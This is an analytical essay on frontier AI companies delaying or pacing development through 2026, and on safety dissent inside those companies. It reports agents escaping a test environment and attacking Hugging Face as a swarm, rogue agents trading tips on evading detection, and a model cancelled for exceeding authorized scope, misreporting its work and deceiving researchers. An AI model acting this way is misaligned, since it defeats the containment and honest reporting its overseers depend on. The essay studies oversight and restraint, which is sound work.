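| **Most capable models in training** (OpenAI, 2026) | OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems | Unclear | Time and, by OpenAI's account, competitive position | Loss of control |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra** (OpenAI, September 2026) | Poor results in alignment tests | Never released, but a successor came out in November | A planned October launch | Loss of control |
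| **Pretraining of the next Claude model** (Anthropic, November 2026) | Better alignment and protection against theft | At least six weeks | Time in a close race | Loss of control and theft |
| **Full internal use of one model** (Anthropic, 2026) | More testing | Open-ended | Less help for Anthropic's own staff | Probably loss of control |
| **General release of new frontier models** (Anthropic, 2026) | Filters against misuse must improve | Open-ended | Possibly lost sales | Misuse |

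The cases that stem mainly from the behavior of the models themselves are all from 2026.

### Delays before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject, but published only a small version. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages. Two graduate students published their own copy of the full model in August, so the delay kept the technology from the public for about six months rather than nine. OpenAI released the full version in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

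Anthropic gave up more in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the field, according to its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. It released Claude only when the gap between it and other public models had narrowed. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and taken a market that Anthropic might have had. This is the clearest early case of a company giving up a lead to avoid a race, although a young research company might have been slow to launch a product anyway. The public still got a capable chatbot in November 2022, little more than half a year after Anthropic could have offered one.

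OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, outside experts looked for dangerous uses, and a nonprofit ran an early test for loss of control, checking whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. But OpenAI also spent those months improving the model. During the same period, Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, where the chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft limited the length of conversations but kept the chatbot running.

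In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of a downloadable model because OpenAI could not withdraw it once it was out. It was released in August. Other delays that year were unrelated to danger. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed its largest model because engineers were struggling to improve it, and the Financial Times reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trouble training its next model on Huawei's chips.

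OpenAI also withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, a few days after release, because it flattered users excessively. The developers had not intended this, so the update was misaligned in the plain sense of the word. But nobody feared losing control of it, and a company can withdraw a misaligned model simply because it is a bad product.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, writes that the agents had escaped a test environment and attacked systems unrelated to their task. They worked as a swarm, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed.

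No criminal had asked for the attack, so it gave developers a reason to fear the models themselves. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries about what a more capable and equally misaligned swarm would do. In September 2026 he warned that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

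*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also kept quiet about an earlier episode. Rogue agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to swap tips on evading restrictions and detection. No known pause followed that episode, so publicity may have influenced what OpenAI did next as much as the agents' behavior did.

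EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after the Hugging Face attack. The attack had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain such models, and OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model can operate tools. OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

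OpenAI had a second reason for caution. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, mentions early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the critical level of hacking ability, which triggers the halt clause in the company's Preparedness Framework. This is the closest any safety framework is known to have come to stopping a training run, though the attack alone would have been reason enough for caution. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and said the model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in September.

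### Amodei's two essays

On September 12, days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest, Amodei called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons, both concerning loss of control rather than misuse. The first was the attack on Hugging Face, which he urged every frontier company to treat as if it had been its own. The second was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

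Amodei used the word "pacing" for slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, and proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier company, with access similar to an employee's. They examine training methods as well as finished models, and can publish their findings without the company's editorial control.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
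3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

For the second step, according to Parekh, Amodei prefers checkpoints based on what a model can do, because he thinks companies could more easily game a limit on computing power. For example, a model able to break out of common test environments would need certified alignment properties before release. On the third step, he considers a ban on using AI to make biological weapons feasible, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement barely possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon. He also thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allows.

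Altman agreed the same day. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to admit independent evaluators too. The heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also expressed support. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells more chips when developers hurry. The executives who agreed gave up nothing, since Amodei's plan would slow their rivals as well.

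OpenAI kept its promise about evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16 that METR and three other research organizations would begin work inside the company. This gives some support to Amodei's idea of a race to the top, although a White House accord had also encouraged the step. Parekh also connects Altman's reply with OpenAI's planned share listing. But a delayed listing is poor evidence of restraint, because it postpones fundraising rather than training, and companies often wait for a better market.

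The second essay, dated November 30, turns the plan into principles for a law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a model whose capabilities had outgrown its safeguards. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. This wait targets recursive self-improvement by interrupting the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next.

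OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds, but the proposal does not specify the exact thresholds. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

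### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026, but canceled the launch in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's safety head, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorized and the other of whether it properly reported what it had done (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

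This is the best evidence in the table that fear of misaligned AI restrained a company. The launch was only weeks away, and the problem was the model's behavior rather than its users'. The model was also supposed to handle more complex tasks without human help, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. It would therefore have had less supervision than its predecessor despite needing more.

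OpenAI might also have canceled the model for commercial reasons, without fearing a loss of control, as it had withdrawn the flattering update in 2025. Businesses do not want to give their files and passwords to an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and another incident after the attack on Hugging Face would have been especially damaging. But these reasons partly depend on the same danger, since customers and regulators would object to the model because it was hard to control.

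OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and still offer customers plenty of new products. Besides GPT-6 Astra, it had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. If it can do everything GPT-6.1 Astra could have done, the cancellation delayed those abilities by one or two months. If it also passed the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the delay ended as we would expect if fear of misalignment had caused it.

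### Anthropic's postponed training run

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

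Only the alignment work is clearly about misaligned AI. Protecting the weights mainly keeps them from criminals and foreign governments, though that could also make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers. Fear of losing control therefore explains part of the six weeks, but it is impossible to say how much.

Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The first group moved indefinitely, so the transfers could slow Anthropic for longer than the delay itself. They would also be an odd choice for a company that only wanted to look careful, since it needs specialists in pretraining to race.

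Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic limited full internal use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further. This small step is better evidence of fear of the model itself than the much more visible pause on public releases, because it restricts Anthropic's own staff.

That pause applies to the general release of new frontier models, and Anthropic will lift it when its filters against misuse improve. It is evidence that fear of misuse restrains Anthropic, and should not count as evidence that fear of losing control of AI does. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, remain available, so the pause costs the company little until it has another model ready to sell.

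One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that the training delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Amodei had a political reason to announce the delay, since he said Anthropic's voluntary steps demonstrated belief in the law he was proposing. The embedded evaluators could help establish whether the delay was real by comparing the original training schedule with what Anthropic's computers did in those weeks.

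The delay caused Anthropic no visible financial loss, and investors do not seem to have expected a large one. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated over the weekend. An earlier post, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, described a hypothetical pause that reduced the company's valuation by perhaps $2 billion a day. In that scenario, Anthropic stopped because the evidence that its models were safe had collapsed, which would be bad news in itself, whereas the real delay came with an assurance that nothing had gone wrong.

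### How much progress six weeks is worth

METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If progress stopped completely during a delay, the growth forgone would be

growth forgone = 2^(delay / doubling time) − 1

Six weeks is about 0.38 of a doubling at the recent rate, so a complete stop of that length would forgo about 30% growth in the time horizon (2^0.38 ≈ 1.3). The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and six more weeks of normal progress would bring them to about 35 hours. At the earlier rate, when the time horizon doubled every seven months, the same delay would have forgone only about 15%.

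The AI Futures Project estimated a far smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay. At METR's rate, two to three days of progress is a gain of 1% to 2%.

The gap exists mainly because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can keep running smaller experiments, finding better training methods and improving existing models. The new model will benefit from whatever they learn before pretraining starts in January. Losing only two to three days out of 42 would mean that Anthropic makes up about 95% of the delay, but Amodei expects the smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all)" of it.

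Both could be right, because Amodei is talking about Anthropic's schedule and Lifland about when dangerous capabilities arrive. Suppose the next model comes out five weeks late, but Anthropic starts training the one after it on the original date. Customers would wait five weeks for the next model, while a danger that first appears in the later model would arrive almost on time. If every later training run also starts six weeks late, Lifland's figure is too low. The 30% is an upper limit for Anthropic, and applying it to the world also assumes that no rival fills the gap.

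Anthropic's other new measure may matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Its staff can still use the model for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Lifland estimates the effect of such waiting periods if developers keep to them throughout the coming acceleration of AI research:

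| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with high uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer period generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, a two-week wait can have a larger effect than a six-week delay, because developers repeat the wait with every model and cannot use their best research tool during it. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, though, and the company calls it an experiment that it can end.

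### Did the attack slow anyone down?

Tan's model of the AI race predicts that a survivable accident will slow the race only if governments change what developers stand to gain or lose. The attack on Hugging Face was such an accident. OpenAI paused training and canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed its training run, all before any new law required it. These decisions count against the strictest version of Tan's prediction.

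However, this case does not isolate the effect of fear of misaligned AI. Politicians were discussing urgent regulation by September, and a company that expects a law may act early to influence it or to avoid blame. Recursive self-improvement was also speeding up, and Amodei gave it as his first reason for slowing down. The attack may have changed the developers' minds about the danger, or about what would happen to them if they ignored it.

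The companies also kept releasing models. After Amodei's September essay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, then GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and its two newest models in November. Rojas notes that Google also kept releasing frequent updates. These releases do not rule out a slowdown, because the companies had begun work on most of them before the essay, and a pause in training would affect products only months later. METR's doubling time can't show whether progress has slowed since July either, because it describes a longer trend. But by early December there was no sign that the frontier as a whole had slowed.

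Amodei considers Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a complete six-week stop would use up nearly half its lead and delay the frontier by six weeks, but if OpenAI were only two weeks behind, the frontier would be delayed by two weeks. If the companies were level, Anthropic would fall behind without delaying the frontier.

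### A short delay or a full pause

Amodei's case for a short delay is strongest when the delay is measured against what one company can tolerate. But six weeks is only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two he wants for alignment research, even if Anthropic makes up none of the delay. At METR's rate, a year without progress would mean missing a roughly tenfold increase in the time horizon.

Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little, because he expects researchers to need many years before they can be highly confident of aligning superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious about a deal. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

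Whether the United States can slow down and keep its lead depends on how long it would take to learn to build advanced AI safely. A modest slowdown can fit within that lead if a year or two of careful engineering is enough, but if the work takes a decade, no lead is long enough and only an international agreement would help. The evidence so far does not show how long the work would take. However, OpenAI cancelled a model that was less well aligned than its predecessor, which shows that alignment does not reliably improve as models become more capable.

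Another reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Amodei with an example. Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of developing AI safely in a hurry, and its rivals have only 60%. The world would then be less safe if the careful company stopped and its rivals continued. This is Tan's argument about a developer who believes itself safer than its rivals, and it has the same weakness, since every company can believe this about itself. The argument also assumes that the company stops for good. A company that stops for a few months and keeps its place does not leave AI development to its rivals.

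The critics also disagree with Amodei about how to slow down. He would block models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power companies use for AI research, and thinks today's methods of assessing risk make disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough unavoidable. Regulators can measure computing power more easily than alignment, but Amodei has a point that companies might find ways around such limits. The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to leaving the choice to the industry at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A slowdown that binds every company equally would help it stay ahead.

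AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the outputs of American models and could steal the models and methods. If that is right, each month of a pause would shorten the American lead by less than a month. Better protection against theft, one of the two things Anthropic wants to use its six weeks for, would make the lead last longer.

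## Safety dissent inside AI companies

Executives decided on the delays of 2026, but some employees fear misaligned AI more than the executives do, or are less willing to accept the risk. Employees can object to their managers, and a board can overrule or replace the chief executive. Public warnings can get lawmakers involved, resignations take skilled workers from a company, and a bad reputation makes it harder to hire replacements. But dissent restrains AI development only if it delays a release or a training run, and most of the famous cases had other effects instead.

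### The board that removed Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board was unusually free to do this because it belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to humanity rather than to investors. Four of the six directors voted for the removal, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

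Altman returned within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever himself signed it. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman left the board.

A law firm hired by OpenAI to review the board's firing of Sam Altman concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Many people had assumed that the directors feared a dangerous model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts can be right, because directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them about safety may want to replace him even if they don't fear any particular model.

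No public record shows that the crisis changed the timing of a training run. OpenAI postponed its GPT Store, a marketplace for customized chatbots, from November to January because the upheaval had kept it busy. But it opened ChatGPT's voice feature to free users during the crisis.

The revolt showed that employees can force a frontier company to change course, but they used that power to bring Altman back. Money was one likely motive, since OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The board had also barely explained why it fired him. Since September 2024, a committee of OpenAI's board has been able to delay a launch until the company deals with safety concerns. This power is narrower than the power to fire the chief executive, but it is easier to use because postponing a product does not force the staff to choose between him and the board.

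### Departures and a letter in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

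The departures did not visibly slow OpenAI. It had launched GPT-4o the day before Sutskever announced he was leaving, and two weeks later said it had begun training its next frontier model. If the departures slowed any work, it was probably safety research.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public when other channels fail. They did not ask any company to slow down.

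Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, was one signer. When he left OpenAI that spring, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists wrote about these exit agreements in May, OpenAI released most former employees from them and said it would not take back their shares. Dissent in 2024 therefore reduced the financial risk of criticizing OpenAI after leaving.

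OpenAI did postpone one release soon after the letter. In late June it delayed a new voice mode by a month, saying that the model needed to get better at refusing some content and that its servers had to handle millions of users. Only the timing connects this delay to the dissenters.

### Warnings before the attack

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times uncovered the exchange, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries part of its report.

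The reporters saw the messages themselves, so this is unusually good evidence that the company put a release date ahead of an internal warning about control. The employees had also identified a real weakness, since the agents later broke out of their test environments. Better monitoring might have caught the agents earlier but might not have prevented the attack.

However, any warning looks wiser after a disaster. Executives at a company of OpenAI's size probably receive many warnings, and nobody outside knows how many they acted on or how many were mistaken. Yang's (2026) Chinese summary of the Times report, for the news site DoNews, includes OpenAI's reply. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster.

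Before the attack, OpenAI kept to its release date despite a safety concern raised in internal emails. After the attack, it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra over the results of its own alignment tests. In Wei Dai's terms, the attack had made the problem legible to the people in charge. The two concerns also differed, because the emails criticized a procedure, while the tests produced results that executives could compare with those of an earlier model.

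### A letter that managers signed too

In July 2026, after the attack, employees of several frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signers by July 28 (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society might need to buy time, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

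The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the means to slow down later if necessary, but did not ask their employers to delay anything.

The letter is hard to call dissent because its signers include Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Junior employees risked little by agreeing with their bosses in public. On the four-step scale, the letter is a statement, and no change to a release or training run can be traced to it.

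Some personal comments published with the letter were more demanding. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race "deadly" and wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone.

Schulman also thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, meaning that people share this belief and know that others share it. This can change behavior in a trust dilemma. A Google researcher who sees hundreds of worried peers at OpenAI and Anthropic has more reason to think a joint slowdown could work. The letter could therefore help make an agreement possible even though its signers gave up nothing.

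### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts had reached 100 million people two days later. By paddo's count in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), they eventually drew 28 times as many views as Leike's resignation from OpenAI.

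Coxon, who had worked among the people he described, wrote that many at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". His account of Anthropic describes the racing effect, in which fear makes developers hurry. It conflicts with Amodei's denial that Anthropic is rushing to get there first.

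Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to journalists. If that is right, companies are not exaggerating the danger to advertise their products. Coxon is only one witness, and his view of either company was limited to the people he worked with. But Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he gave up his shares to leave, so he had no obvious financial reason to invent the story.

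In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Earlier events suggest that the resignation did not cause this call, although paddo quotes Amodei saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July. OpenAI had published a document on pacing its own model development on August 18, and Altman's reply to Amodei mentioned discussions "in recent weeks", as Reece reports. Both reasons Amodei gave, faster progress and the attack, also predated the resignation.

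The attack probably influenced both men. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that it contributed to Coxon's resignation, and Coxon thought the attack had made agreements between American companies more likely. The resignation might still have hastened the essay or made it bolder, and dated drafts could show whether it did. If Anthropic was already planning to admit outside evaluators in August, Coxon affected at most the timing of the announcement.

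Amodei also proposed less than Coxon wanted. Coxon thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which goes well beyond pacing. Anthropic postponed a training run almost three months later. Public alarm may have made that decision easier, but nothing on record connects it to the resignation.

### Robinson and the dismissed researchers

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and helped draft the company's framework for handling risks. He announced his departure in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, arguing that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed OpenAI's culture and its rush from one launch to the next.

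OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of protection keep an ordinary human mistake from becoming a disaster (Beijing News, 2026). His argument is especially strong for loss of control, because a company can learn from a failure only if it can still correct the system afterward.

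OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may well be true, but Robinson accepted that the company improves its safeguards after failures and objected to waiting for them. His essay came too late to influence the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, although objections he raised while working there may have contributed. OpenAI kept releasing models the following month, so his departure did not noticeably delay its launches.

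In the same week as the essay, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside researchers who examined it. OpenAI said all three had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information. The three researchers said this was a pretext and that the company was punishing them for speaking openly about safety or working with outsiders. According to them, Wang coined the term "pacing", which Amodei and Altman had both just adopted.

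The public evidence does not show who is right. The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging colleagues from speaking up. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because the remaining employees cannot check it. An internal memo assured them that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to cut its ties with METR, but OpenAI instead went ahead with its plan to admit METR in November.

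### What a resignation costs a company

Most resignations delay a company very little. Suppose 200 equally productive researchers are working on a company's next model, and the company needs three months to replace anyone who leaves. One resignation then delays the model by 1/200 of three months, or about half a day. To cause a delay as long as Anthropic's six weeks, 92 of the 200 would have to leave at once.

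Losing a leading scientist, or a group that left together, would be a much bigger loss than this average suggests. But the company could move other people onto the project, and AI systems now do much of the work. As AI systems do more, a strike or a wave of resignations becomes a weaker threat, so employees who want to use this kind of pressure have a reason to do so soon.

It also matters where people go next:

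| | Left | Next step | Effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sutskever** | OpenAI, 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence | One more competitor |
| **Leike** | OpenAI, 2024 | Safety research at Anthropic | A safety researcher moved to a rival |
| **Kokotajlo** | OpenAI, 2024 | AI forecasting and policy | Little direct effect |
| **Benton** | Anthropic, 2026 | Outside evaluation at METR | One fewer safety researcher at a developer |
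| **Coxon** | Anthropic, 2026 | Left the industry | One fewer pretraining researcher |

Only Coxon clearly took capabilities research out of the industry. Sutskever's departure, like the earlier ones that produced Anthropic, created another developer. When safety researchers leave, the company loses some of its ability to find problems, while the people making its models more capable keep working. Their departure slows the company only if it refuses to launch a model until someone has done the missing safety work.

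### Leaving or staying

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that researchers at these companies should leave if they truly put safety first. He believes safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of shipping the next model. He noted that Altman and Amodei had just given speeches to the UN Security Council that were very similar to his own, yet their companies were still racing.

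He also rejected the main excuses for racing, that China must not reach recursive self-improvement first and that the company making the argument is the only responsible one. He thinks the United States, China and the companies are all unprepared to build AI safely, so it matters little which of them wins. This will not persuade anyone who thinks one developer is much safer than the others.

Bengio had an interest in the outcome because he was also recruiting. His nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that will not scheme against people, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He emphasized that LawZero answers to no shareholders. But OpenAI also began as a nonprofit that meant to be safer than its rivals, so nonprofit status alone guarantees little.

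He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Many insiders also argue that less conscientious people would take their places if they left. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Joe Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who expect this and stay, though they are terrified of the systems they are building. Companies make the same argument about their rivals. It is more plausible for an individual, since a company will usually fill an empty post, but it does not show that the person who stays achieves anything.

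Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company and spoke out. The day after the resignation, he wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Benton, who used to work for Hubinger, says the 10% estimate is sincere.

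Hubinger's assessment can support either choice. If Anthropic is sincere and lacks a plan, it needs people who might find one, and the best models to study are inside the company. But if nobody finds a plan in time, those people will have helped a company build something it cannot control. If Wei Dai is right, even successful safety work could make that happen sooner.

Whether it is best to stay or leave depends partly on a person's job. A pretraining researcher who leaves the industry slows development slightly without reducing safety work, while a safety researcher's departure mainly reduces safety work, unless the new job contributes more to safety than the old one did. Bengio's advice is therefore much more convincing for people like Coxon than for people like Hubinger. Benton took a third option and joined an organization that checks the companies from outside. He argues that the public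 will not demand restraint while it cannot see what happens inside them.

### Who is left to object

Departures can also change the makeup of a team. Suppose 30 of a safety team's 100 members would object to a risky launch, and ten of those 30 resign. If their replacements are as likely to object as the original team was, three of the ten will, and the number of objectors falls to 23. If the most worried candidates have taken Bengio's advice and no longer apply, the number will be closer to 20.

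OpenAI's history partly fits this pattern. It lost three of the directors who had removed Altman, then the leaders of its Superalignment team, then Robinson and the three dismissed researchers. Robinson described himself as one of the longest-serving employees after three and a half years. Rapid hiring explains some of this, but such short tenures still leave few people who remember what the company used to promise.

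But OpenAI still had objectors after the departures of 2024. Two employees complained about monitoring long afterwards, and staff ran the tests that led the company to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. That cancellation is the best argument for staying, because it happened after employees found a problem, while no resignation has been shown to delay or stop a launch or training run.

Employees who stay help only if they keep objecting. Coxon told Time, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible. A company can employ hundreds of frightened people without slowing down if each of them thinks that way. Outside evaluators are under less pressure to go along, because the company cannot dismiss them individually, but they cannot stop a launch as a board or chief executive can.

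## United States policy

Unlike outside evaluators, the US government can stop a launch. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to hold back another model. Both times officials worried that people would misuse the models for hacking. As of December 2026, no public federal decision to slow an American developer had been based on fear of losing control of an AI system.

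Several official documents do mention that danger, though, and the table shows what each of the main statements and decisions was about.

| Date | Statement or decision | Loss of control | Misuse | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2023** | Biden's executive order | Named | Named | Not named |
| **October 2024** | Biden's security memorandum | Partly, through tests for models that act maliciously on their own | Named | Implied by "competitors" |
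| **February and May 2025** | Vance's remarks | An interviewer raised it | By authoritarian governments | Named |
| **July 2025** | AI Action Plan | Research on AI control | Named | Named |
| **June 2, 2026** | Order on frontier models | Not named | Hacking | Implied by "adversaries" |
| **June 12, 2026** | Export controls on Anthropic's models | Not named | Hacking, by officials' account | The ban covered all foreigners |
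| **September 14, 2026** | Trump's post on AI | Dismissed | Not named | Implied by talk of winning |
| **September 29, 2026** | White House accord | Named, as alignment and unintended hacking | Named | Not in the reported terms |

### Biden's order and memorandum

The *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a class of powerful models by the dangers they might pose. These explicitly included evading human control through deception, as well as helping amateurs make biological weapons and enabling serious cyberattacks. Developers who used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model had to report their plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

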